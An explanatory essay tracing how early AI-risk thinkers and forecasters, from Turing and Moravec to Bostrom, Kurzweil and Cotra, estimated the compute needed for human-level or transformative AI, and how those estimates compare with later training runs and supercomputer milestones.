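# Did early AI-risk thinkers underestimate or overestimate the compute needed for transformative AI?

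## What "the compute needed" means and how an estimate can be checked

Since 1950, people who expected machines to reach human intelligence, and worried about what would follow, have tried to estimate how much computing power, now called "compute", this would take. Their estimates range from a home computer of the 1990s to more than all the computers on Earth could supply. Much of this range reflects real disagreement about minds and machines, but some of it arises because people were answering different questions. "The compute needed for AI" can mean the speed of the computer that runs a finished program, the total arithmetic used to produce the program, or all the computing its inventors used to find out how to produce it.

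The earliest of these estimates came from the British mathematician Alan Turing and his wartime colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s about machines that would overtake their makers. Both saw danger in the prospect. Three forecasters followed: the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Moravec and Kurzweil were more enthusiastic than worried, and they matter here mainly because writers on AI risk used their numbers. Those writers include the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; the economist Robin Hanson, who disputes many of Yudkowsky's conclusions; Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and the researcher Carl Shulman. Ajeya Cotra is hardly early, since large language models already existed when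 her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* appeared in 2020. She is included because she described in far more detail than her predecessors what it might take to train transformative AI.

They were also estimating different achievements. Several wrote about machines as capable as a person, and Bostrom about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in almost every field. "Transformative AI" is a newer and looser term. Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra later did her work, used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test that an AI could pass in any of several ways. It could do, without human help, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that brings about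 such a transition. It could do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs, or for more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human labour. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons could themselves drive the transition.

A system could pass that test and still lack many human abilities, so transformative AI may need less compute than a machine that matches people at everything. Cotra's definition is easier to measure. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, she meant AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

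### Amounts and speeds

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Total computation is measured in FLOP and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), much as distance is measured in miles and speed in miles per hour. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI use a total of 10^23 FLOP as a threshold, but one version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives it as 10^23 operations per second. A machine that fast could repeat the training of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020, in about three seconds.

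Older estimates are given in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. MIPS convert into FLOP/s roughly at best, because an instruction may only move a number from one place in memory to another. An error of a factor of two hardly matters, though, because the estimates disagree by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two estimates that are six orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a million.

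### Running, training and research

For language models, two rules of thumb turn a model's size into FLOP. Both appear in the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model of this kind consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets, and it handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some other number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter:

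running compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

In training, the computer must also work out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. This backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so each training token takes six operations per parameter instead of two:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that presented the model, reports 3.14 × 10^23 from the same calculation. Running the model takes about 2 × 175 billion, or 3.5 × 10^11, FLOP per token.

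To convert that figure to a speed, we have to choose how fast the model should work. Cotra puts average human reading at about four words a second. If a word counts as one token, which slightly undercounts tokens, GPT-3 needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to work at reading speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a peak speed roughly 700 times higher for one H800, a widely used AI chip. The model would not fit into that chip's memory, however, so arithmetic speed is not the only requirement. Training GPT-3 would take the same chip ten years at full speed, which real runs never reach. At the 15 to 35% of peak that Denain and Wu assume for this kind of training, it would take between 29 and 67 years.

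Both rules leave out some of the compute. The largest omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically took less than 10% of the total in the models they examined. Attention takes a larger share when the text is long, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes it in the formula, along with the compute used for the vocabulary, which matters in small models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so only the active parameters count. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Its training on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would make the estimate about thirty times too high.

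If a developer keeps a model's size secret, outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. The European Commission's guidelines use both this method and the training rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces examples of each. In one, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens requires 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the training rule. In another, 370,000 hours of chip time gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed.

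An estimate of the compute needed to run a system does not determine the compute needed to train it. By the two rules, training GPT-3 took as much compute as having it process 900 billion tokens, which would take about 7,000 years at reading speed, whereas a person is ready for work after two or three decades. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) estimates that the ratio of training to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower when taken from brains than when extrapolated from language models. The essay offers no good explanation for this gap, and I doubt anyone has a settled one. So a thinker who started from the brain could be about right on running compute and far too low on training compute.

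Research compute is harder to measure because it includes every failed experiment. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, who write for the same institute, only 9.6% of that went into the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. These are shares of money, with wide error bars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP performed is probably larger. Even so, final training runs seem to account for the smaller part of the spending, and one company's spending excludes the experiments at other companies that it learned from. A later company can skip some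 of the experiments, so building a system for the first time can take far more compute than building it again.

### Needed with which methods?

Whether an amount of compute is enough depends on the method, and the method can change quickly, as it did after GPT-3. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger models and only a little for more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues calculated in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, should be trained on 4.3 to 12 trillion tokens, at least fourteen times the number used for GPT-3. Interpolating from their figures suggests that the same compute would have produced a better model if it had been used to train one with perhaps 30 to 45 billion parameters on more than a trillion tokens.

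For this reason, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and treated later improvements separately. Forecasters use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since such a reference year.

Other claims concern programs that nobody has written. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, a 1982 processor. He added that he would not be surprised if humans got it to run on a 1995 home computer after something like a hundred or a thousand years of work. Those claims are about running the best program that could exist. The essay's own estimate concerns a program somewhere between the first version and the best possible one. It gives 75% odds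 that a single 2023 gaming PC could run an AI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, but only after its builders have spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. The first version might be vastly more wasteful, so one could accept all these figures and still expect the first transformative system to need a whole data centre.

The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, its data and its training compute. On their fit, each tenfold increase in efficiently used compute lowers the error by about 11%. These laws alone can't be used to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, because they don't specify how low the error must fall before an AI can do a scientist's job. Cotra therefore took a target from biology.

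### What the record can show

Suppose someone in 2000 had predicted that 10^23 FLOP of training would produce transformative AI with the methods of 2020. GPT-3 used three times as much and was not transformative. One such run is weak evidence against the prediction, since its developers may have used the compute badly. But if many well-funded groups use that much compute, have strong incentives to find the best known methods, and still don't produce transformative AI, then the compute was not sufficient with known methods and the prediction was too low.

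Cotra applied this reasoning to her own estimates. By her account, the most expensive training run of 2019 was that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She argued that if a transformative model could have been trained for that price, or for a few hundred times more, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with massive economic impact. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero, treated the evidence as gradually weaker between 10^23 and 10^27, and made no adjustment above that. This removed about 30% of the probability from her hypothesis that training would take about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. The argument is weak in the middle of the range because nobody had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2020, so she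 had to assume that investors would have funded such a run if it were likely to succeed.

Real training runs have since reached that range, and they are better evidence. Improvements in methods strengthen the test, because an amount of compute that is not enough with the methods of 2026 was not enough with those of 2020 either.

A failure with known methods doesn't refute Yudkowsky's remark about the 286, because an unknown method might still succeed. Objections to his claim rest instead on the chip's limits. One critic pointed out that handling every pixel of a live video takes more operations per second than a 286 can perform. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, probably too little to hold what a capable mind has to know. The brain provides an upper limit for the best possible program. Since the brain produces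 human intelligence, that program should need no more computation than the brain performs, however much that is. But we can't infer from this how much computation the programs people currently know how to write will need.

Overestimates are harder to detect. If a forecaster says transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP, its absence is consistent with the forecast at every level of compute below that figure. Steady progress at much lower levels can make the estimate look too high, but only the arrival of transformative AI with less compute would prove that it was. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, still treats artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) as something yet to be invented.

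Even if transformative AI arrived, checking an estimate against it would take some care. If a company trained a transformative system with 10^28 FLOP, using methods a thousand times more efficient than those of 2020, an estimate of 10^31 FLOP "with the methods of 2020" would have been exactly right, although the training run used a thousandth of that amount. How soon an estimate could be checked would also depend on the definition of transformative AI. Karnofsky's detailed test is based in part on what AI systems can do, which an evaluator could in principle establish within months. Cotra's requires the world economy to grow at 20 to 30% a year, and a sufficient system might exist for some time before the statistics showed that growth.

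## Pioneers who thought the machines were nearly fast enough (1950 to 1980)

In 1950 Turing was writing programs for the computer at Manchester, which could store about 165,000 binary digits. He thought that a machine able to pass for a person would need several thousand times as much storage and probably no more speed. His test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years a computer storing about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it. A program could do that and still be unable to do a scientist's job, so his figure is for something much easier than transformative AI.

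Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and Turing favoured the low end. He believed that higher kinds of thinking used only a very small part of this and that visual impressions probably took up most of it. He therefore thought 10^9 digits should be enough to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man". That is 125 megabytes, far less than GPT-3 occupies. He considered 10^7 digits practicable with the techniques of 1950, only a factor of 100 short.

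Turing's argument about speed is weaker. He pointed out that the computer parts corresponding to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety. But billions of neurons work simultaneously, while a computer in 1950 carried out its instructions more or less one at a time, so the speed advantage makes up for only about a thousand neurons. The margin disappears unless nearly all of the brain is irrelevant to conversation, which is roughly what he believed about its storage.

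Turing thought the real problem was programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be discarded. That comes to 1.1 billion digits, so he expected the program to fill the machine's entire store. He suggested a faster method, which was to write a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it. He assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also expected the experimenter to try one child machine after another, much as evolution does but with more intelligence. The teaching and the trials are early versions of training and research, but he did not estimate how many operations either would take. He saw that a machine taught only by reward and punishment could receive no more information than the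 number of rewards and punishments, so he proposed also giving it instructions in a symbolic language.

By Turing's own figures, programming was almost the only obstacle to thinking machines, though he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. In the 1950 paper, he also remarked that people who hoped machines could not think, because the consequences would be too dreadful, needed consolation more than refutation. In a lecture the next year, he said that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

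In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative. He also expected computers to send pulses faster than the brain does. Like Turing, he focused mostly on how a mind is organised. More than half of his paper deals with meaning, the recall of information and "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that act together.

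### McCarthy and the missing ideas

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held for decades that the hardware was already good enough. As late as 2007, he wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Most AI researchers, he added, believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas and that nobody could therefore predict when it would reach human-level intelligence. His student Moravec recalled him joking that reaching it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy acknowledged that some people thought much faster machines were necessary as well as new ideas.

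McCarthy discounted speed. He argued that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do what a person does, its programmers have not understood the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It lacked the human skill of dividing a position into parts and analysing them separately, and made up for this with many millions of times as much computation. He expected that once researchers understood such skills, programs could play at human level with far less computation.

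This may well be true of the best possible chess program, but it has a serious weakness as a guide to how much compute AI needs in practice. It treats a program's failure on a small machine and its success on a big one as signs that the programmers lack understanding, so neither result can count as evidence of a hardware shortage. It also doesn't help us estimate how long the missing ideas will take to find, and computers keep getting faster in the meantime, as McCarthy himself noted.

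### Moravec's gap of a million

Moravec came to the opposite view by trying to make a computer see. In the early 1970s he worked on simple stereoscopic vision with Stanford's PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at about 1 MIPS. He later recalled that the machine was hugely too slow to do even this in real time (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). His project was a vehicle that would use a television camera to find its way around obstacles. According to *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec 1977), the program needed several minutes of computing for each frame. He often had to process tens of frames to test a change, which took hours. Some promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so testing them would have taken days or weeks.

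Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, estimated the shortfall in computing power in two ways, one of which used human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges. If all of it processes images at the same rate as the retina, the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10 computer would take at least 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He later based his best-known estimates on the retina.

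His other method was to count switching events. He assumed that the nervous system contains 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and that each can change about a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 binary changes per second. For the PDP-10, he calculated how many distinct states it could reach in a second and got the equivalent of at most 27 million bits, or 8.5 million after allowing for instructions whose order makes no difference. The brain's rate was therefore between 1.5 and 4.7 million times the PDP-10's, which he rounded to a million. In 2004 he recalled the estimate as 10^12 operations per second, which is what a million machines of 1 MIPS would deliver.

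Moravec's count measured the brain and the computer in different units. For the brain he counted every neuron that could switch, and for the computer he counted instructions, each of which involves many transistors switching. He saw this problem himself. A processor made of 100,000 devices that switch in 100 nanoseconds makes 10^12 changes a second, and by that measure the PDP-10's circuits were only about forty times behind the brain. Most of the gap in his count came from using the circuits as a general-purpose computer. By 1998 he no longer thought that counting neural switching was a very useful way to measure computation.

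McCarthy's reply to the 1976 essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), contains the best objection to it. He calculated from Moravec's figures that the PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if a brute-force method of seeing existed, he should have been able to demonstrate it, slowly, on a single picture. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, which McCarthy called "simply false". McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time were adequate even with a billion times the processing power.

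The objection refutes the claim that only speed was missing, but it is weaker against the claim that slow computers were holding the research back. Two days is a tolerable wait for a demonstration, but nobody can develop a vision program at two days a picture when each change takes tens of pictures to judge. Moravec compared AI with early aviation, where engineers refined their wings after they had engines powerful enough to get a clumsy aeroplane off the ground. McCarthy was talking about running compute for a program that nobody had written, while Moravec had experienced a shortage of research compute. McCarthy partly conceded the point, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec proposed.

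Moravec thought the increase could come quickly. In 1976 a small computer somewhat less powerful than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 with memory when bought in bulk, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He worked out a network through which they could all exchange messages. He also expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would reduce the price of a human-equivalent machine to $1 million by 1986. In his 2004 account, he described the plan as a project on the scale of the Apollo programme that would spend a few billion dollars and about ten years connecting a million microprocessors, while researchers developed the algorithms on the machine as it grew.

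Nobody funded such a project, and prices fell more slowly than he had hoped. In 2004 he reported that Virginia Tech had built a cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes performing over 10^13 operations per second for about $6 million, a record low cost. That is roughly $600,000 for 10^12 operations per second, so the price he had expected for 1986 arrived about eighteen years late. By then he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed to 10^14 operations per second.

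### Why AI's computers stayed at 1 MIPS

Moravec's colleagues found his estimate "horribly pessimistic", which was reasonable given the computers they had. These had run at about 1 MIPS for twenty years, so if AI needed a million times more power, success was out of reach for anyone working in the field. The estimate also clashed with what computers could already do. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* notes in the early researchers' defence that they could hardly have imagined a machine could solve differential equations with ease yet lack the power to play with children's blocks. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but he thought the idea preposterous for sight and hearing, which take in megabytes of raw data every second.

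His other explanations were less flattering. By his account, many early AI researchers worried that their machines were much too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. When results stayed sparse, they stopped raising the subject, because there seemed to be nothing they could do about it and saying it aloud might have made AI look impractical and cost them their funding. He also accused influential colleagues of snobbery, saying they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics and looked down on problems of engineering and scale. These opinions are somewhat less reliable because they come from a frustrated researcher describing people who disagreed with him.

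As computers improved over these decades, AI laboratories mostly got the same speed for less money. Moravec recalled that a 1 MIPS machine cost a million dollars in the 1970s, while a workstation of that speed cost tens of thousands in the mid-1980s. The largest scientific computers of 1977 were about a hundred times as fast as the PDP-10, but they cost around $10 million each. An individual researcher had much less than a whole PDP-10, because many people shared it and convenient programming languages wasted most of each user's share. Moravec estimated that in the worst case each user had 10,000 bits per second, which by his own measure is four billion times less than the brain.

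In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked why nobody in AI had simply used a bigger machine, and whether the field could have advanced faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec replied that the main reason was lack of money, and that McCarthy's belief that more power was unnecessary was a minor one. He said the few million dollars spent on supercomputing for AI over several decades would not have bought one serious machine, and most existing supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Moving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would have given those laboratories a hundred times more computing power, or about seven years' progress, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. He added that attempts to build cheap special-purpose machines usually took about five years,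 by which time ordinary computers could do the same work for less.

So the two views went largely untested. Decades of disappointing results at 1 MIPS counted against the existing programs, but could not show whether they lacked ideas or speed, because hardly anyone varied the speed. Chess was an exception. In 1977 a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs, running on a machine about twenty times as fast as those previously used for computer chess. Hanson doubted how far such cases generalise. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess and image analysis because those fields seemed to depend on processor speed, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge.

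## Estimates from counting the brain's operations (1988 to 2008)

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to build a supercomputer for AI, let alone run an Apollo project around one. When he made his case again in his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated how fast a computer had to be to do the same job as one well-understood part of the nervous system, rather than counting switching events as he had before. Others used his result or made their own counts of the brain's operations. For the next twenty years, people usually estimated the compute AI would need by working out how many operations per second the brain performs, and then asked when computers would be that fast.

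### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's choice was the retina, because robot-vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in its best-known form. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second. A vision program took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So a computer that replaces the retina needs

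10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the whole brain.

This method does not require knowing how a neuron computes. Paul Hughes, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, objected that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, might also process information and raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had compared the retina's output with a program's, so his figure already included the contribution of every mechanism in the retina. This is an advantage over his count from the 1970s, but it applies only to the retina. To extend the estimate to the whole brain, he had to assume that a given amount of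 nervous tissue does about as much useful computation elsewhere as in the retina, and then decide how to measure the amount of tissue.

Moravec changed how he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. By his own 2004 account, in *Mind Children* he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. That implies the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina's 100 million, or 10^12 in all. By 1998 he put the number at 10^11, which would have lowered the estimate to 10^12 operations per second. But by then he was scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose to 10^14 instead. He reasoned that two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get as much computation as possible out of each cubic millimetre, regardless of the number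 of neurons.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, thought that volumes could not be compared because the two tissues are built so differently. He preferred to scale by neurons, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. He seems to have got the direction wrong, since scaling by neurons gives a smaller factor, which would make Moravec's figure too large. His better objection was that the retina has to be a thin sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and may compute much more in the same space. Moravec accepted that the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed the retina's circuits unusually tightly, because vision is so important and space in the retina so scarce. Or the need to keep the retina thin and transparent may have prevented better designs that the rest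 of the brain could use.

The factor of 100,000 is doubtful. Moravec described the human retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but anatomy textbooks give it an area of about 11 square centimetres. With that area and Moravec's thickness, the brain is only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. So a figure of a billion instructions per second for the retina can yield anything from 10^12 to 10^14 for the brain. This hardly mattered for Moravec's purpose, because he believed that computers were doubling in power every year, and at that rate they improve by a factor of 100 in less than seven years.

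Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one, so Deep Blue played chess like an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion, the two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain performed 10^16 operations per second, Kasparov would have been using about one part in three thousand, which sounds just as plausible because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

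### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10^14 as the low end of a range. For the high end he counted signals between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10^17 operations per second

A synapse is a connection through which one neuron affects another. The exact product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded. He counted each bit that crosses a synapse as one operation, which is a convention. He also considered whether the exact timing of signals matters. Simulating it to a thousandth of a second would multiply the total by ten, but he left the total unchanged because he thought his other inputs were, if anything, too high.

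He thought the true requirement could not be much above 10^17 and might be far below it. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need that redundancy. He saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected evolution to have optimized a simple task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought, so a difference in redundancy was unlikely to have made the retina-based figure too low.

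Bostrom noticed that the low figure of 10^14 operations per second might not be enough for the first human-level AI. It allows only 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, so programmers would have to replace whole groups of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that behaves the same way. They might not learn how to do this until they had built a complete artificial brain neuron by neuron. In that case, the first human-level AI would need about 10^17 operations per second, and only its successors could run on 10^14.

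The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed about 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching 10^14 from there would take about six doublings, and reaching 10^17 about sixteen. Bostrom assumed a doubling every 12 to 18 months. He expected 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, which is up to two years later than those doubling times imply. These dates were for the best supercomputers, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use machines of that speed. He expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI quickly, partly because a machine that matched a human mind would think twice as fast once its processors were twice as fast.

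In a postscript added in 2005, Bostrom reported that models of the early stages of hearing, scaled up to the whole brain, also gave about 10^14. This supports Moravec better than the chess match does, since it comes from a different sense. The same postscript discussed the Blue Brain project, a Swiss collaboration with IBM that planned to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in fine detail on a machine performing 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain in that much detail would need about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a hundred times his upper bound. Even that figure assumes only about a million such columns, or 10 billion neurons, a tenth of the number he had used in 1997. He thought the project, if it succeeded, would provide hard evidence of an upper limit.

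In the abstract of the paper, Bostrom had promised to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century. In 2008 he clarified that one could also outline a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

### Higher counts and later ones

Kurzweil's estimates fall between Bostrom's two. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10^16 per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he took 10^16 to be enough to reproduce what the brain does. Sandberg had reached the same number in his comments on Moravec by counting signals between about 100 million small columns of cortex. Kurzweil consistently predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test in 2029.

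In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (2006), J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, argued that Kurzweil and Moravec did not really disagree. He said Moravec had in mind clever programs that reproduce the function of a piece of brain, while Kurzweil assumed that programmers would have to simulate the brain in more detail. Hall's explanation is right but incomplete, and it means that the choice between 10^14 and 10^16 depends mostly on how good one expects the software to be. People who expect better software will choose the lower number.

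Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered imitating the brain much more closely. An emulation copies a particular brain closely enough to behave like it, so its builders need not understand how the brain thinks. Grace (2015), who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, summarises their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop considered most plausible. Modelling each neuron as a unit that fires or does not takes 10^18 FLOP/s. Modelling the electrical behaviour of the parts of each neuron takes 10^22 FLOP/s, and adding the cell's chemistry takes 10^25. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy these speeds in 2019, 2033 and 2044 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and in 2042, 2068 and 2087 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers.

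The estimates span eleven orders of magnitude, from Moravec's 10^14 to the figure for the chemical emulation, mainly because it is unclear how much of the brain's activity a program can leave out. Measuring the brain more precisely would not narrow the range much.

The most thorough later attempt, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy in 2020, expressed that uncertainty as probabilities. Carlsmith compared several methods. He counted signals at synapses, as Bostrom had, and looked at programs that match a part of the brain at its own task, as Moravec had. He also considered how much computation the brain's energy supply could support under the laws of physics. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He added that this assumed the right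 software, which might be very hard to create. His central figure is ten times Moravec's and a hundredth of Bostrom's upper bound, so the figures of the 1990s held up well as estimates of the compute needed to run a brain-like program.

Other forecasters used hardware trends without making their own count of the brain's operations. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the growth of computing power. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude too slow. Legg has credited Kurzweil's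 1999 book with persuading him that computing power would keep growing exponentially. Around 2010, he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI in about 2028.

At about the same time, the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, published a web tool called *The Uncertain Future*. Visitors entered their own probabilities for things like future hardware growth and the amount of hardware AI would need, and the tool calculated the probability that AI would arrive by each year. This was a more honest way to handle a range of many orders of magnitude than picking one number from it, though the results could be no better than the visitors' guesses.

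### When the hardware arrived

The supercomputers came roughly on time. TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by how many FLOP/s each achieves when solving a large set of equations. IBM's BlueGene/L reached 1.37 × 10^14 in June 2005, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*, so a supercomputer reached Moravec's figure for the brain within the years that Bostrom had given. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed Bostrom's upper bound of 10^17 in June 2018 when it achieved 1.2 × 10^17, near the middle of his range of 2015 to 2024.

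One of his intermediate dates was too early. In 2000 he expected IBM's Blue Gene to exceed 10^15 operations per second around 2005. The first machine to do so was a different IBM computer, Roadrunner, which TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) lists at 1.026 × 10^15. The delay is relevant to a forecast in Bostrom (2000), *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, that supercomputers would reach 10^17 before 2019 even if their speed doubled only every two years. That calculation works if it starts from 10^15 in 2005. Supercomputers reached 10^15 three years later than that, but their speed then doubled about every 17 months, and they reached 10^17 half a year before 2019.

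In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 home machine to do the same by 2030. He and Yudkowsky differ on when supercomputers reached that speed. Moravec wrote in 2004 that several had already passed it. Yudkowsky (2021) puts the year at 2008 and says that Moravec "just about nailed this part", though his essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects using estimates of the brain's operations to forecast when AI will arrive.

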